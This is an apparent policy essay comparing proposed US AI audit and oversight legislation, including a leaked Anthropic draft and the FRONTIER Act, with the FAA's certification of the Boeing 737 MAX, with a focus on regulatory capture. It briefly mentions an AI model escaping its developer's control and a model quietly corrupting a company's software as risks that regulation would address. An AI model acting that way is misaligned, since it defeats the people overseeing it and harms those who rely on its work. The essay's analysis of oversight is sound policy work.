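Members of the US Congress disagree more about the terms of outside checks on AI companies than about whether to have them. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with support from both parties. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the developers of the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license and oversee the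 auditors, according to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they would register with the Commerce Department, and that the AI company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

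These terms are stronger than Boeing's old arrangement. The evaluators would work for separate organisations and would have a legal duty to report the worst dangers to the government, whereas Boeing's unit members had no specific duty to report doubts during development. But a duty that covers only imminent risk would miss many problems. In 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. That was the best time to fix the design, but the danger was not imminent because the aircraft was years from carrying passengers.

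The draft bill's rules for choosing evaluators are weaker than those Boeing now works under. The FAA must approve each new member of Boeing's unit. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The experience of factories in Gujarat supports this prediction. Even with a ban on paying for results, an evaluator would want next year's contract, and the company would decide who gets it.

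*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance and a body to oversee the auditors. That body could assign evaluators as well as license them. Assigning them, for example by lottery, would help more with lenient evaluators than with ignorant ones, because an assigned evaluator may still not understand a new model as well as the people who trained it.

The draft would also make it hard to stop a release. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the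 public. Hashim reports a critic's complaint that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

In aviation, the company bears the burden of proof. Boeing could not deliver a MAX to an airline until the FAA had approved the design, so even a captured regulator had to sign an approval. Under Anthropic's draft, the regulator could favour a company by doing nothing. Officials would have no certificate to defend and might leave auditors no written reasons to examine. If Congress adopts such a system, it could at least require the department to record each warning from an evaluator and explain every decision not to go to court.

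Anthropic had defensible reasons for wanting a judge involved. Hashim, though very critical of the draft, describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch". A government that can block a model at will can punish a company it dislikes or favor a rival, and a court hearing makes both harder. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a company spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". But in June, Anthropic had published a framework that asked Congress to authorize the government to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). The October draft kept that power but made it much harder to use.

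Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in December that the text was an attempt to put the framework into legal language at the request of some congressional offices, and was not a complete bill. He accepted responsibility for presenting it badly and for the breadth of its section on overriding state laws, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes his statement. He also said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and safety rules that could delay or prevent a release.

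Evaluators with that much access could see abandoned tests and internal arguments, which gave Congress its best evidence about Boeing. They would also work alongside the company's engineers every day, which can lead officials to adopt a company's outlook. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce that risk, but some expertise would be lost.

### Governments that want their companies to win

In November 2023, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. They preferred codes of conduct and argued that the risks lay more in how people used AI than in the technology itself. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with American ones. The argument about use is serious, and a government can believe it and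 also welcome its benefit to a domestic company. The three countries did not get everything they wanted, as the Act does place obligations on general-purpose models, which Qiao and colleagues note have applied since August 2025.

American officials have openly treated AI as a source of national strength. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an executive order that revoked policies seen as barriers to innovation, economic competitiveness and national security. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump was urging Congress to replace state AI rules with a federal law, while Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules unless the federal law was rigorous. When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he said it would protect Americans and keep the United States "the global leader in AI".

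Critics sometimes underrate the case for a single national law. Few people would want fifty states to certify airliners separately, and AI companies can reasonably object to fifty sets of safety rules. Whether overriding state laws shields the companies depends on what replaces those laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The override was to last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A time limit helps if Congress is likely to act again before the override expires.

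Bullock also writes that the White House spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws. Its statements and actions shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. The shift suggests that officials' deference to the industry had limits. It also resembles the FAA's habit of tightening supervision after something alarming happens.

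China's position is harder to judge from outside. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes Chinese rules that provide for official oversight, security assessments and inspections of AI services with significant public influence. These rules give the government formal powers over its companies that the US government mostly lacks. It could still favour them by excusing safety failings to help them catch up with foreign rivals. A foreign auditor would have to see how officials had used their powers, and neither government would readily show that.

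### Research on capture in AI policy

Researchers disagree about which kind of capture to fear. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that artificial bottlenecks on AI development could concentrate the industry and create opportunities for capture. Both concerns resemble Stigler's account of companies using regulation to keep out competitors. Other scholars worry more about weak rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines public comments to regulators, cites a 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge on how companies use "AI safety" against oversight.

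It also cites a 2024 study by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence, and 13 mentioned advocacy. The experts' beliefs are useful for deciding where to look for influence. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, however, those beliefs cannot show that companies changed any particular decision against the public interest.

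Anthropic has faced both accusations within a few months. Safety advocates said its October draft was too weak. In December Amodei said he had personally written several alternative structures for SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, and most of the company's letter proposing amendments. He also said Anthropic had pushed several states to pass stronger laws than the one California adopted in 2025. Online critics accused him of using strict rules to hold back open models that threatened his business, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

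Both accusations could be partly right, since a company might want strict rules for its competitors and weak enforcement against itself. But a chief executive's drafting of a bill, like a railroad lawyer's letter about the commission he hoped to influence, is only evidence of an attempt at influence. Capture depends on what the legislature or regulator then does. A stalled Senate bill may be a better case to investigate. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. The company reportedly wanted AI developers to disclose risks publicly, which would have made the bill stricter, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models, and removing that power would have made the bill weaker. The senators' drafts and correspondence might show whether they gave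 way because of the arguments or because of who was making them.

### Where AI differs from aviation

Aviation has detailed technical standards that regulators and manufacturers have argued over for decades. MCAS exposed serious gaps in them, but EASA could still cite a wiring rule that the MAX had broken. AI auditors have far fewer standards to cite. Government institutes from several countries published areas of agreement on automated testing in February 2026, according to Qiao and colleagues, but AI has no accepted equivalent of aviation's rule that a hazardous failure must have a probability below one in ten million. OpenAI's governance blueprint would strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator. A critic at the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's requirements depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not specify. For example, an audit is hard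 to interpret until someone has decided what a model must pass.

AI also has no general practice like the validation of foreign aircraft. Companies can offer a model online in many countries at once, and a foreign institute that dislikes the test results may be able to do little more than publish them. The European Union has binding rules and a large market, so it is the most likely to play the role for AI that EASA plays for aircraft. But EASA missed MCAS because others had not flagged it as important, and a European AI regulator that began with the company's own list of risks could make the same mistake.

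Accident investigation is also much less developed for AI. A plane crash is obvious, and international rules already settle who investigates it. If a model helps a criminal or quietly corrupts a company's software, it may be unclear that anything has happened, or that AI was responsible. But investigators of an AI incident could have better evidence than the Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash, who could not interview the crew. If the company has kept the exact model, its instructions and its activity logs, investigators can rerun the model thousands of times.

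Competition gives AI regulators another advantage over the FAA. Boeing is the only American builder of large airliners, while several American companies compete to build the leading AI models. A regulator can compare their test methods, hire specialists who have worked at more than one of them, and ask why one company found a danger that another missed. Competitors also sometimes want different laws. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, while Anthropic was circulating a different text by October.

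Competition among AI companies does not guarantee that their regulator will be independent. Amodei recalled that all the large AI companies had strongly disliked SB 1047, so rivals can oppose a rule together. They are also racing to release models, and Boeing's race with Airbus did not make Boeing more careful. Where a state hosts several companies, officials might favour the whole industry or only the companies the government likes. An auditor should therefore compare decisions across companies and also check whether the regulator ever imposes a serious burden on any of them.

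The small number of companies makes a thorough audit more practical. Belfield expected a few companies to do large training runs once or twice a year. For five to ten companies, that is five to 20 runs a year worldwide. Companies have released models more often than that, but auditors could examine every important decision even if there were several times as many. The FAA, by comparison, had delegated powers over aircraft design to 74 organisations.

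Outsiders can also test a released model with modest resources. Only a few authorities have the pilots and simulators to re-examine an airliner, but a university group can put thousands of questions to an AI model over a weekend. Such tests can catch a company making false claims about its product, but they cannot show how the model behaved before the safety filters were added or how models used only inside the company behave. Outsiders can check those only if the company grants them access or the law requires it.

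### The aviation checks and their AI equivalents

Most of the checks that revealed something about the FAA and Boeing have at least a partial equivalent in AI.

| Check in the MAX case | AI equivalent | Does it exist? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | International certification of national AI regulators | Only as a proposal; Qiao and colleagues' review uses public information | The regulator's files and staff, and a sample of company evidence |
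| Certification record | Safety policies, test results and reasons for each release | Partly, and often under the company's control | Full results, including abandoned tests and earlier drafts |
| Compelled evidence | Legislative inquiries and court cases | Yes, where the law allows | Internal messages and sworn testimony |
| Expert review | Panels of independent specialists | Partly; several panels study AI risks in general | Design documents and the engineers who wrote them |
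| Inspector general's audits and staff surveys | Audits and confidential surveys of AI regulators and evaluators | The auditors exist, but many of the regulators do not | Staff interviews without managers present |
| Foreign re-examination | Tests by another country's AI institute or regulator | Partly | Anything from ordinary use to the model's internal workings |
| Accident investigation | An independent body for serious AI incidents | Incident databases exist, but no established international system | Activity logs and the exact version of the model |

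Closing some of these gaps would take few resources. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that inspectors general and Congress's audit office should check how government agencies use AI. The Commerce Department's inspector general could also examine how CAISI deals with the companies it evaluates. Each year, auditors could ask CAISI's staff, in confidence, whether managers had ever softened a finding because a company objected. This would be most useful if it started before an accident, since the FAA's safety staff answered similar questions only after two aircraft had crashed.

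Foreign access would be harder to arrange, because host governments fear espionage as well as embarrassment. They could let a visiting team work on the company's premises and choose a few of the cases it examines, but allow it to take away only conclusions and no technical data. The panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX worked under comparable limits and still seriously criticized the FAA. The panel had access to Boeing's compliance documents and engineers, which it would not have needed just to check the FAA's procedures.
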